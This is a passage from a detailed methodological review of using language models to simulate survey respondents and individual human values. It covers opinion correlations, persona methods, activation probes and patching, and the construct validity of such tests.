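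The first two columns are connected. Suppose there are two equally large parties, and opinions are uncorrelated within each party. If party explains 9% of the variance in each of two opinions, Robinson's equation gives a correlation of .09 between them. If a model raises party's share to 36%, the correlation rises to .36. A model that exaggerates the difference between parties will therefore also exaggerate the correlation between opinions that are unrelated within each party.

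Bang and colleagues sampled Qwen's and Gemma's answers from each model's full probability distribution, so the exaggeration in these two models doesn't come from using only the most probable answer.

### Why adding randomness seems to help

Researchers often try to make simulated respondents more varied by raising the model's temperature, adding a life story, or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. In tests by Bang and colleagues, these methods weakened the correlations, but mostly by making each respondent answer more randomly. With Qwen, reliability was 33% to 59% of the level people reached over ten days.

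Random noise in answers weakens the correlations between them. If the noise in two answers is unrelated, their correlation equals that of the underlying views multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a model's simulated views on two issues correlate at .5, while people's answers correlate at .2. If both simulated answers have a reliability of .9, they correlate at .45, which is clearly too high, but at a reliability of .4 the correlation falls to .20 and the simulation appears to be right.

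Bang and colleagues checked for this by sharpening the model's probabilities, which removes much of the noise. Sharpening raises each probability to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. At a moderate setting, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 94% and 6%. On the policy survey, sharpening brought Qwen's reliability close to the human level for four common types of persona. But the error for these personas across all the correlations rose from about 1.5 to between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with 1.1 between two human samples, so the apparent improvement had depended on the noise.

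### Giving each persona stable hidden traits

Their own method makes simulated respondents differ from one another in lasting ways. It adds three kinds of randomly chosen traits to each persona prompt:

- how closely the person follows politics
- how important six of Schwartz's values are to the person, from tradition to universalism
- how the person's view on each issue compares with the views of people who share their politics

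Personas who follow politics closely have no stated deviations from the typical views of people with their politics, while those who rarely follow it deviate on most issues. For example, one prompt describes a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people with his politics, but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

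After sharpening the model's probabilities, Bang and colleagues shift the answers up or down each scale until the totals within each party match those from a separate human sample. This step needs published survey totals but not individual people's answers.

On the policy survey, this method made Qwen's respondents almost as reliable as people. Their correlations between issues were 1.10 times as strong as people's, and the overall correlation error was 1.68. To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues also estimated each method's error at 90% of human reliability. Their method had the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys. For Qwen on the policy survey, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative.

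Adding hobbies and routines to the prompt instead of the hidden traits gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts were not the reason for the improvement. It is less clear how much the language model itself contributed. Bang and colleagues also left the hidden traits out of the prompt and added them to the answers as numerical adjustments. At human-level reliability, this achieved most of the improvement on Qwen but almost none on Gemma.

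Leaving out the value ratings raised the error from 1.68 to 1.78 on Qwen but lowered it from 1.84 to 1.74 on Gemma. The ratings may have had mixed effects because the method chooses each one independently, so it can produce combinations that are rare under Schwartz's circular model of values.

The method worked less consistently on GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not provide the probabilities needed for sharpening. There, the method beat simpler personas when the researchers matched overall survey totals, but not when they matched totals within each party. Simulated respondents still reacted too strongly to persuasion. News-style texts moved real people's opinions on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved the opinions of Qwen's simulated respondents by 0.39 to 0.48 with the hidden traits and by 0.64 without them.

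Researchers must also name every issue in advance, because the stated deviations don't carry over to other issues. Nobody has tested the method outside US politics.

The most serious limit for representing individuals is that the hidden traits are random. The real man behind the example may be more liberal on climate policy than other Democrats, rather than less. Random traits make the population more realistic, but if anything they should weaken the correlation between a simulated respondent's answers and those of the person described in the prompt. Bang and colleagues say that they do not match individual respondents.

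### Questionnaires that measure one thing instead of several

The same excess appears outside politics. *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit from August 2026, and its October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, used a survey in which 263 employees in Lithuania responded to 68 items about their performance, their engagement and their attitudes to change at work. The models saw the profiles of 100 of these employees but none of their answers. In the follow-up, which covered 47 text-generating models, the average correlation between two items was .36 for the median model, compared with .25 in the 100 employees' own answers.

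Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many items. The strongest dimension accounted for 33% of the variance in these employees' answers and 49% in the median model's. The questionnaires are supposed to measure distinct things, such as a person's energy at work and how absorbed they become in it. The models tended to blur such distinctions and make each employee broadly positive or negative about everything. In the August audit, 67% of subscale pairs were too strongly related to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the human data.

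A simulated person's answers agree with each other too much. This raises internal reliability, which was .88 for the median model and .81 for people, so a researcher who treats higher reliability as better would prefer the simulated answers to real ones.

Comparisons of factor structure can mislead too. The audits used Tucker's coefficient, which equals 1 when items relate to the underlying dimensions in the same way in both datasets. For work engagement, the models averaged .86, but shuffling the items still gave .76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. For work performance, the models averaged .83 and shuffling gave only .37, which makes the match much more meaningful.

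The August audit also trained a classifier to distinguish simulated employees from real ones. For the median model, when the classifier was shown one of each, it rated the simulated employee as more likely to be simulated about 99% of the time. It could not detect respondents generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces each item's distribution and the correlations between items without a language model. However, the copula had the advantage of being fitted to the same employees. The classifier may have relied on how rarely the models used the ends of the scale, so its success doesn't prove that it recognised unnatural combinations of answers.

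For a fairer comparison, the audits fitted another copula to the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not seen. An overall score from 0 to 1 combines distributions, correlations, internal reliability and relations with other variables. This copula scored .82, the best language model .81, and the real answers of the 100 employees .89. However, the score is too noisy to rank the best models against people. When the October audit used only these 100 employees as the reference, eight models scored above .79, the average for other samples of 100 employees.

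Newer models were no better. In eight of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one, and in five of these the drop was larger than sampling noise. The audits used minimal reasoning, but that probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because in an August test of six models, more reasoning raised the score for three and lowered it for the other three.

### What wrong correlations do to research

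Incorrect links between answers matter to anyone who uses simulated data to study what predicts an opinion or behaviour. The October audit trained a regression to predict employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement, then tested it on other real employees. The regression explained 28% of the variance in performance when trained on real answers and 10% when trained on the median model's answers. For 22 of the 47 models, it did no better than predicting the average performance for everyone.

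In 2023, researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies. It rated groups such as Democrats and Muslims from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and its average ratings were fairly close to the human ones. The researchers then estimated how the ratings depended on age, education, party and other characteristics, and 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from those based on people's answers. Of the coefficients that differed, 32% had the opposite sign. Someone relying on the simulation could have concluded that young people liked a group more than older people did when the reverse was true.

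### Schwartz's circle in invented people

With some prompts, models can produce realistic correlations between values. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each model answered all the items in one conversation and repeated this 300 times for each type of prompt. The researchers compared the correlations between values in the models' answers with those among 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

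With only the questionnaire's usual instructions, the models' answers did not resemble those of a human population. The best results came from asking a model to answer as a person who stresses one value, such as protecting nature or obeying rules, and the correlations between values then closely matched Schwartz's circle.

The models could therefore infer much of a value profile from one priority. But the differences between personas came from the prompts, which covered the whole range of values and so made it easier for the circle to appear. Rozen and colleagues also used invented personas, so they had no real person's answers to check each profile against.

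### Between the group and the individual

Correlation tests check which answers go together but not who gave them, so they fall between group-level and individual-level tests. A simulator can reproduce every correlation in a population without producing anyone who resembles a real person. In the example below, people and simulated respondents answer three yes-or-no questions, and each combination of answers shown makes up a quarter of its row.

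| | Combinations of answers |
|---|---|
| People | no-no-no, yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes |
| Model H | yes-no-no, no-yes-no, no-no-yes, yes-yes-yes |

In both rows, half the respondents say yes to each question, and the answers to any two questions are uncorrelated. Yet no simulated respondent gives the same three answers as any real respondent.

Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare whole sets of answers. For each real person, they find the simulated respondent whose answers to 100 questions are most similar. They take the distance within which 95% of people have their closest match and divide it by the corresponding distance between real people. A result of 1 means the simulation covers the population about as well as another human sample would.

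On the World Values Survey's US sample, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. Answers drawn independently from the human distributions scored 1.16, and answers from a Gaussian copula scored 1.04. Both methods had an advantage because they were fitted to the people used in the test. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap in some cases, but no language model did better than the copula. Kumagae and Kaneko also found that independently drawn answers did about as well as real ones on an existing summary score for correlations, so even a test designed to detect missing links between answers can fail to do so.

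A perfect score on their measure would not show that a model represents individuals accurately. The measure uses the closest match anywhere in the simulation, so shuffling the simulated respondents would not change the score. A copula can likewise generate a realistic population without information about any particular person. In the October audit, no language model predicted an employee's answers better than other employees' answer frequencies did, not even the models that best reproduced the correlations.

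A model may predict individuals well and still fail a correlation test. Best guesses leave out whatever is unpredictable in people's answers, which can make the guesses too strongly correlated. If a model is given only which of two parties each person supports, its best guesses on any two issues that divide the parties correlate perfectly, while people's actual answers do not. In the August audit, averaging the answers of all 37 models gave an overall score of .56, lower than any single model's, because averaging removed much of the variation between respondents. However, the squared error of an averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual predictions.

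## Looking for individual values in a model's activations

The tests so far use a model's answers, which may not show everything the model encodes about a person. Ahn and colleagues found that people's records contained more usable information than the models' answers reflected, and the models may encode some of it internally. Researchers can look for it in the activations, though most studies of this kind have looked at groups, politicians or invented characters.

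### Linear probes and interventions

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and revises this list layer by layer. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes the result. Both add their output to the list, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can record the numbers, called activations, at any of these points.

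A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If two activations are 0.8 and 0.3 and their weights are 2 and −1, the prediction is 1.3. Researchers fit the weights on one set of prompts and test them on another. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information that a linear probe recovers by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. In steering, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those the model computed for another prompt. If the model's answers for a Democrat become more Republican when activations are patched in from a prompt about a Republican, those activations influence the answers.

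### Decoding the opinions of groups

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, ICLR 2026) used linear probes to predict how 22 demographic groups would answer survey questions. The predictions were 52% to 66% closer to the distributions of human answers than the models' own answer probabilities. Fine-tuning gave similar accuracy but needed nearly 300 times as much computation.

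The information emerged in the middle layers, and Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the unembedding, the model's last step. According to a summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* on the website Paper Notes, retraining only that step closed nearly the whole gap. This fits Meister and colleagues' finding that models describe a group's opinions better in stated percentages than in token probabilities. Jahanparast and colleagues also found features in the attention heads that responded to particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's answers closer to or further from a group's opinions.

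However, the linear probes had an advantage over the models' own answers because they were trained on real survey answers. Some of the improvement could come from learning which answers are popular in general, rather than how groups differ.

### Readable, faithfully arranged and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes three properties of the information about groups in a model's activations. The information is readable if a linear probe can recover each group's opinions from the activations. It is faithfully arranged if groups with similar opinions have similar activations and groups that disagree have different ones. It is used if changing it changes the model's answers.

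To test the arrangement, Robbani compared 169 demographic cells, each defined by two characteristics, such as Asian and Hindu, or Democrat and aged 18 to 29. Robbani measured the human distance between two cells as the average Wasserstein distance between their answers in Pew's American Trends Panel. To measure the model's distance, Robbani gave Mistral-7B a short description of each cell, with no opinion question, and compared the activations at the last token. If young and old Democrats answer alike but young Republicans answer differently, then in a faithful arrangement the two Democratic cells are close together and the Republican cell is further away.

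Robbani then calculated the rank correlation between the human and model distances at 1,089 locations in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads. With so many candidates, the highest correlation will be partly due to luck, so Robbani selected the best head using some of the prompt wordings or cells and measured its correlation on the rest. The table shows the resulting ranges and the effect of changing the identity in the prompt.

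| Characteristics defining the cells | Corrected correlation | Effect of identity swap, as share of error | Same, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | .59 to .63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | .58 to .63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | .50 to .52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | .41 to .52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | .30 to .41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
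| Race and religion | .21 to .32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

One attention head in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six types of cell. The wording could have caused this, since words such as "Democrat" and "Republican" already differ in meaning. Robbani checked this with a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into numbers representing its meaning. After controlling for distances in the encoder, the head's correlations were still .35 to .59 for five types. For the sixth, race and religion, the correlation was .23 and could have been chance. A second family of models, based on Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern, mainly in a different head.

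The answers depended much less on identity. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved Mistral-7B's predictions towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, which is less than 2% of the total error of about 0.37. The percentages in the table come from another set of questions, on which the average was 3.2% for this model and 3.9% for the instruction-tuned version.

These percentages make the model look less responsive than it is, because the error includes mistakes that the model makes about every group. A model could reproduce the differences between groups perfectly and still have a low percentage if it was equally wrong about all of them. The real gap between groups is a better basis for comparison. In Robbani's one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, and swapping their identities moved the prediction by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the gap.

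Even so, Mistral-7B's predictions for a group were hardly closer to that group's answers than to another group's. The instruction-tuned version got the direction right in 64% of pairs, but its average error was nearly twice as large. Newer models may behave differently, since the simulated respondents in Bang and colleagues' study exaggerated the differences between parties.

Robbani also patched activations to test whether more faithful arrangements influenced the answers more. For each type, Robbani used 12 pairs of cells and 20 questions per pair, and replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer at the token that stated the identity. In layer 11, which Robbani had chosen in advance, only the race-and-ideology type had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Patching there moved the answers 42% as far as a full identity swap did, although this type had one of the less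 faithful arrangements. The education-and-income type had one of the most faithful arrangements, but patching had no reliable effect on its answers in any layer.

A model might store the same information in several layers, in which case patching one of them would change little. Robbani patched two layers together only for age and party, where the second layer added almost nothing. Part of the arrangement also disappears when the prompt includes an opinion question. For education and income, the correlation for the head in layer 11 was .67 without a question and .10 with one. Robbani still found no relation between arrangement and influence when measuring both with a question in the prompt, but six types are too few to rule out a relation.

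A linear probe trained on the 128 activations of the head in layer 11 came 21% to 31% closer to the survey distributions than the model's own answers did, which agrees with Jahanparast and colleagues' result. But the average of the other cells' answers to the same question, which ignores who is answering, was a better predictor than the probe. For age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for a linear probe and 0.133 for this average.

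When Robbani ranked the cells on each question separately, the linear probes' rankings correlated with the real ones at between −.05 and .07. Even with the survey's sampling error, correlations of at least .81 were possible. The improvement therefore came mainly from learning the typical answer to each question, just as predicting item means well can make a model look accurate about individuals. Part of Jahanparast and colleagues' improvement may have the same source, although their linear probes had the harder task of predicting answers to questions outside the training data.

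These weak rankings are compatible with a faithful arrangement because each human distance averages up to 300 questions, and a small tendency that is invisible on one question can become clear over hundreds. An individual's values are harder to recover because a person answers each item only once or twice, while the median cell in Robbani's data contained 132 people.

### From groups to people

A study can use many different personas without testing how well a model represents individuals. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models descriptions of invented voters and measured how strongly each description activated components associated with each political party. It then combined the results into vote shares for elections in six countries. These shares were often closer to survey data than shares based on the models' answers, though the results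 varied between countries and models. The study compared only totals, so this was a group-level test.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied individual politicians. They asked three small open models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all members of Congress, and recorded the activations of every attention head. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale based on voting records. For politicians outside the training data, the best probes' predictions had rank correlations of about .85 with the real positions, compared with about .15 for probes trained on randomly shuffled scores.

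The same linear probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of .72 to .80. Steering with the probes' weights made the models' essays on subjects such as immigration more liberal or more conservative. The activations therefore seem to encode something more general than these well-known scores, which the models might have memorised.

Most of the .85 could still come from party membership. If the two parties were equally large and their members' positions didn't overlap, a linear probe that put every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but ordered the members of each party at random, would have a rank correlation of .75. Raising this to .85 would take a correlation of only about .4 within each party. Kim and colleagues' main results don't separate differences between the parties from differences within them. The models' training data also probably included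 a great deal about these politicians, whereas for most survey respondents the only information available is the record in the prompt.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a preference score for each task, and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the model's activations. A probe trained on a model's default assistant persona also worked for other personas. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe, applied to the evil persona's activations, gave predictions that correlated at .24 with that persona's own preferences. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, steering the activations for the two tasks in opposite directions changed how often the model chose a given task from about 1% to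 99%.

Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the conversation alone could explain their results, by training a linear probe on the output of a text encoder. For the assistant, both methods rated harmless tasks above harmful ones. For the evil persona, the ratings from Gemma's activations reversed, reflecting the persona's preferences, but those from the encoder did not. However, the study compared the ratings with the model's own choices in that role, not with a real person's values.

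In *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), linear probes trained on abstract descriptions of ten values, such as equality and curiosity, also detected these values in stories about concrete events. A model can thus encode which value a text is about without encoding how important that value is to a particular person.

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to decoding real individuals. The researchers had 601 US residents complete decision-making experiments in two of four areas: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, recognising patterns, and dealing with other people. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict a person's choices in one experiment from their choices in another.

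For participants outside the training data, the model predicted better with the person's own record than with someone else's. On risks and delays, its loss (lower is better) was 0.790 with the right record and 0.858 with the wrong one. On pattern recognition, the difference was only 0.006.

Asano and colleagues also trained small neural networks to read people's tendencies, such as their willingness to take risks, from the activations. When the record came from a different experiment on risks and delays, accuracy was .75 for the fine-tuned model and .53 for the original Qwen3-8B. Predicting behaviour towards other people from a record in another area was harder, with an accuracy of .55 after fine-tuning and .57 before it. This result is the most relevant to values because the experiments on behaviour towards other people measured fairness and how people divide money between themselves and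 others.

These were choices in experiments rather than survey answers. The main analyses did not remove what members of the same demographic group have in common, or change the activations to test whether the model used them. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have decoded a real person's survey values from activations beyond what group membership would predict.

### Designing a test for individuals

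Such a study could give a model a real person's record followed by an item whose answer the record does not contain. Researchers would record the activations just before the model answers and train a linear probe to predict the person's answer. They would need to hold out both people and items. If 1,000 people had each answered 100 items, the data could be divided like this:

| | 80 training items | 20 new items |
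|---|---|---|
| 800 training people | 64,000 answers for training | 16,000 answers that test new items only |
| 200 new people | 16,000 answers that test new people only | 4,000 answers for the main test |

In the main test, the linear probe has to use what the activations encode about a new person to predict that person's answer to a new item. This rules out two shortcuts. When only the people are new, the probe can succeed by learning how one fact relates to one item, such as how churchgoing relates to views on abortion. When only the items are new, it can learn that Ana usually gives high answers.

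The linear probe should predict what remains of each answer after subtracting the item mean and the group's deviation from it. Suppose the item mean is 50, Ana's group averages 60 and Ana answers 80. Ana is 30 points above the item mean, and her group accounts for 10 of those points, so the probe has to predict the other 20. A regression on demographic characteristics would estimate the group's part better than averages of very small groups. For new items, these estimates can come from the answers of people in the training set, as long as the probe never sees those answers. Repeated answers from the same people would show how much of the remaining variation is stable.

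A linear probe trained on a text encoder's output for the same prompts would be a useful baseline. If a record mentions daily prayer, the words alone make some answers about religion predictable. If the encoder's probe predicts answers as well as the model's probe does, there is no evidence that the model represents anything about the person beyond what the encoder captures from the text. Researchers should also replace each person's record with one from another member of the same group. Predictions from the wrong record should be unrelated to the part of the person's answers that group membership doesn't predict.

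The last step is to patch activations from one person's prompt into another's and measure how the prediction changes. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the same group, and Ana answers 80 on a new item while Ben answers 40. The model predicts 56 from Ana's record and 52 from Ben's. If patching activations from Ana's prompt into Ben's raises the prediction from 52 to 55, those activations carry three quarters of the effect of swapping the whole record. But the prediction has moved only 3 of the 28 points between 52 and Ana's real answer, so the model still uses little of what makes Ana different from Ben. Patching from other members of the group would show whether the prediction moves towards each person's own answer or rises after any change to the activations.

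The study would need many pairs of people. Robbani had 240 combinations of pair and question for each type of cell, but only 12 independent pairs, which limited what the tests could detect.

Researchers could also steer the model while it answers as Ana, using the deviation that the linear probe predicts for her. If its answer moves from 56 towards 80, and steering with another group member's predicted deviation helps less, the activations contain information about Ana that the model could use but normally doesn't. Researchers would need to choose the steering strength carefully, because when Robbani amplified a patch fivefold, predictions moved away from the target group's real answers in all three types of cell tested.

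## What a test must show to be valid

A model can predict many survey answers without representing anyone's values, since some answers are easy to guess for other reasons. Whether accurate predictions show that a model represents a person's values depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what researchers say it measures.

A university can easily validate an entrance exam by checking scores against students' later grades, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a person values tradition. For such cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) recommends stating how the quality should relate to other things and then testing those relations. If a questionnaire measures how much people value tradition, scores should be higher among religious people, lower among those who seek novelty, and change little within a month.

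Human questionnaires often lack this kind of support too. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the recommendation, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave a practical procedure for testing validity by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant evidence). The highest figures in the matrix should be the reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself (Lancaster University, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*).

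For a simulated respondent, the two methods are the person's own questionnaire and the model's prediction. The figures below are invented correlations between people's scores on two values and two models' predictions of those scores.

| Person's own score | Model J, tradition | Model J, security | Model K, tradition | Model K, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | .45 | .15 | .35 | .34 |
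| Security | .15 | .40 | .33 | .34 |

Both models provide convergent evidence, but only Model J distinguishes the two values. Model K may place everyone on a single scale from modern to traditional and derive both predictions from it. Researchers who reported only its correlation of .35 for tradition would wrongly conclude that it had learned something about tradition in particular. This is a real risk, because *Plausible but Not Valid* found that most of its models blurred distinctions between questionnaire scales that were clear in people's answers.

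A correct prediction is better evidence that a model represents a person's values when the model's input and the answers it predicts were collected by different methods. If a model predicts one set of agree-disagree answers from another, it may succeed partly because the person tends to choose high ratings regardless of the statement. Predicting the same answers from an interview rules this out.

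### What the comparisons rule out

A test needs to compare the model's predictions with the item mean and with a prediction from demographics, or researchers will mistake knowledge of a population or group for knowledge of a person. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* tested how well GPT-5.4 predicted the 2023 answers of 500 members of the Dutch LISS panel. The model was right 47.8% of the time with no information about the person and 50.7% with 34 background facts. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers raised accuracy by 2.4 points, to 53.1%.

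The advantage should also disappear when researchers assign the predictions made for each person to someone else. Ahn and colleagues showed this for GPT-4.1, but they moved predictions between people of different ages, sexes and education levels, so some of the accuracy was lost because the demographics no longer matched. Reassigning predictions only among people with the same demographics is a stricter test, because it prevents researchers from mistaking an accurate stereotype for knowledge of an individual.

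Having people answer the same questions more than once guards against a different error: blaming a model for missing variation that nobody could predict. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how researchers compare models with human experiments and found that few considered noise or bias in the human results.

A model should also predict how new people answer new items, in more than one wording. If it can't, researchers may have shown only that it has learned one questionnaire. *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same small change to a simulation shifted a measure of polarisation by 76 percentage points with one leading model and by 1 point with another. A robustness check on one model therefore can't replace a check on its successor.

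Finally, good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some people. Researchers usually check for this by comparing demographic groups, as Jiang and colleagues did with their inequity index. In the Dutch study, accuracy was similar across sexes, age groups and types of household, but much lower for people with unusual answers, whatever group they belonged to. Some of that gap is unavoidable because any predictor does worse on rare answers. A fair test therefore compares the model's accuracy with a baseline's for the same people.

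### Answers the model has already seen

Most well-known surveys are public, so models may have been trained on them. Hullman and colleagues explain that if a model was trained on the questions used to test it but not on the ones researchers want to use it for, its test score will overstate how well it will do on those new questions. They cite a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new material.

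A model's training data affects whether the test is valid. If the data included the published percentages for an item, subtracting the item mean removes most of the advantage. If the model has memorised individual rows of a public data file, it could identify a respondent from a few answers and reproduce the rest. This seems unlikely for most respondents, but it becomes a serious concern when researchers train a model on the survey itself.

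Checks for memorisation are easy to run but hard to interpret. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that models could reproduce at most 4.7% of its items word for word, and that models that recalled more were no better at simulating employees. However, a model can recall a question without recalling the answers. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested both kinds of recall before simulating a published experiment on climate norms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, but in the registered check it never reproduced the survey figure that participants had seen.

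Hullman and colleagues recommend using models with documented training data or studying material that appeared after training ended. Another option is to define the full set of questions of interest and collect human answers to a random sample of them. The result then holds for the full set, even if the model has memorised some of it, but not for questions outside it.

### The same meaning in every language and group

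Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the items reflect the same value in the same way in each group. Researchers first check whether the same items belong together in each group, then whether each item is as closely tied to the value in one group as in another, and finally whether people from different groups who hold the value equally strongly give the same answer on average.

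If a translation uses a milder word for "important" and everyone who answers in that language ticks one box higher, a comparison of averages would show a difference in values where only the wording differs. Subtracting the item's mean within each language solves this problem for predictions about individuals, but it doesn't help if the item means different things in different groups. Attending religious services, for example, may reflect devotion in a secular city and conformity in a village where everyone goes. A model that draws the same inference in both places will misread people in one of them.

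In the Lithuanian study, the simulated employees gave somewhat different answers in Lithuanian and English, but all the human participants had answered in Lithuanian. Without human answers in English, the researchers could not tell whether the models were inconsistent or whether real employees would have shown the same difference.

### Whether survey answers are the right standard

All these requirements treat the person's answers as correct. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict survey answers, but more questionable if the claim is about the person's values, because people may want to make a good impression or may not know their own priorities. A model that predicted every answer correctly would reproduce these distortions, and it would lose points if it inferred from an interview that a man cares more about status than he admits.

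When a model's prediction conflicts with a person's questionnaire answers, researchers can't assume that the model is right. If they did, they could explain away any wrong prediction as an insight into what the person really values. To show that the model is right and the questionnaire wrong, they need other evidence, such as ratings by friends or choices in which the person gave something up. These sources should also agree with each other more than with the questionnaire.

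Behaviour is also an imperfect standard. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) analysed an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only .11 with a measure of environmental action. Noise alone probably can't explain such a weak relation, because even if the reliabilities were as low as .8 for belief and .5 for action, the corrected correlation would be .17. Time, effort and habit affect what people do, so someone can hold a value sincerely and rarely act on it.

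Language models seem to underestimate this gap between values and actions. When GPT-4o-mini simulated the same participants, their beliefs and actions correlated at .39, even though Li and Ji asked about the two separately. The correlation rose to .49 when the prompt included answers from similar people, and to .75 when it told the model to reason from values to beliefs to norms. The simulated people's actions matched their beliefs far more closely than real people's do. Telling the model to weaken the connection between belief and action did not reliably improve its predictions about action.

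What a model reports about itself can also differ from what it does. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), models made decisions in pairs and said how responsible they felt for the outcome, but their answers had little connection with how much they had compromised. A test meant to cover behaviour must therefore give the model choices to make and compare what it chooses with what the person chose.

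### Advice that follows a person's values

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) tested written advice instead of questionnaire answers. It used 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. The profiles covered 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. Llama-3.1-8B then gave advice on invented dilemmas in which two values conflicted.

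A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ranked the values relevant to the dilemma twice, once by these ratings and once by the user's own scores, and correlated the two rankings.

| Information or method used | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 |
| Demographics | .13 |
| Full value profile | .29 |
| Two values chosen for the dilemma | .37 |
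| Two chosen values, plus activation steering | .48 |
| Two chosen values, plus training for each value | .52 |

Demographics added nothing. The full profile worked less well than a prompt naming the two values that mattered both to the user and in the dilemma, along with relevant values that were unimportant to the user. Combining this prompt with steering or additional training produced the largest gains. Even with the best method, the correlation ranged from about .4 to .6 depending on which value the user put first. It was lowest for people who prioritised power, achievement and similar values, perhaps because these values conflict with the cautious, helpful manner that models learn in training.

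A check with 51 human raters provided some discriminant evidence. When the prompt named two values, the raters saw more of those values in the reply (4.62 versus 4.44 on a six-point scale), while their ratings of other values barely changed. The difference is small, but it comes from the prompt-only method, and the raters did not assess the best method.

The study shows that a model can express priorities it has been given, but it doesn't test whether the model can discover them, because the profile came from the user's own questionnaire. The main results also don't include replies written for a different user with the same demographics, and nobody asked the 152 people whether the advice suited them.

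### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Li and Ji's main finding is that a model can describe people's answers fairly well and still be wrong about what would change them. The experiment they used had tested 11 ways of influencing climate beliefs, support for policies and environmental action. Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from a profile. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average error was 24.3 to 26.1 points, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 of two regressions trained on human data. But when predicting the effects of the interventions, the language models had an error of 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice that of the regressions.

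A model can predict averages less accurately than another model but predict an effect more accurately, because an effect is the difference between two averages. Suppose the real averages are 50 without an intervention and 55 with it. A model that predicts 60 and 65 is off by 10 points both times but gets the 5-point effect right. A model that predicts 47 and 58 is off by only 3 points each time, but its predicted effect is 11 points.

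Showing the models answers from similar people gave all three their lowest error about individuals, but it increased the error about effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, so choosing prompts for their accuracy about individuals made the problem worse. The prompt that told models to reason from values to action gave the most accurate effects, but it also produced the .75 correlation between belief and action, the furthest from the human figure. Accuracy on one of these measures therefore did not guarantee accuracy on the others. The models are old and small, so newer ones may make smaller errors, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

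Even a correct prediction of an effect may be weak evidence. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if it was demonstrably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58, but predicting no effect every time would also have matched 42 of these. The other 16 were stronger evidence, because a model that did not respond to the interventions would be expected to produce fewer than two such matches.

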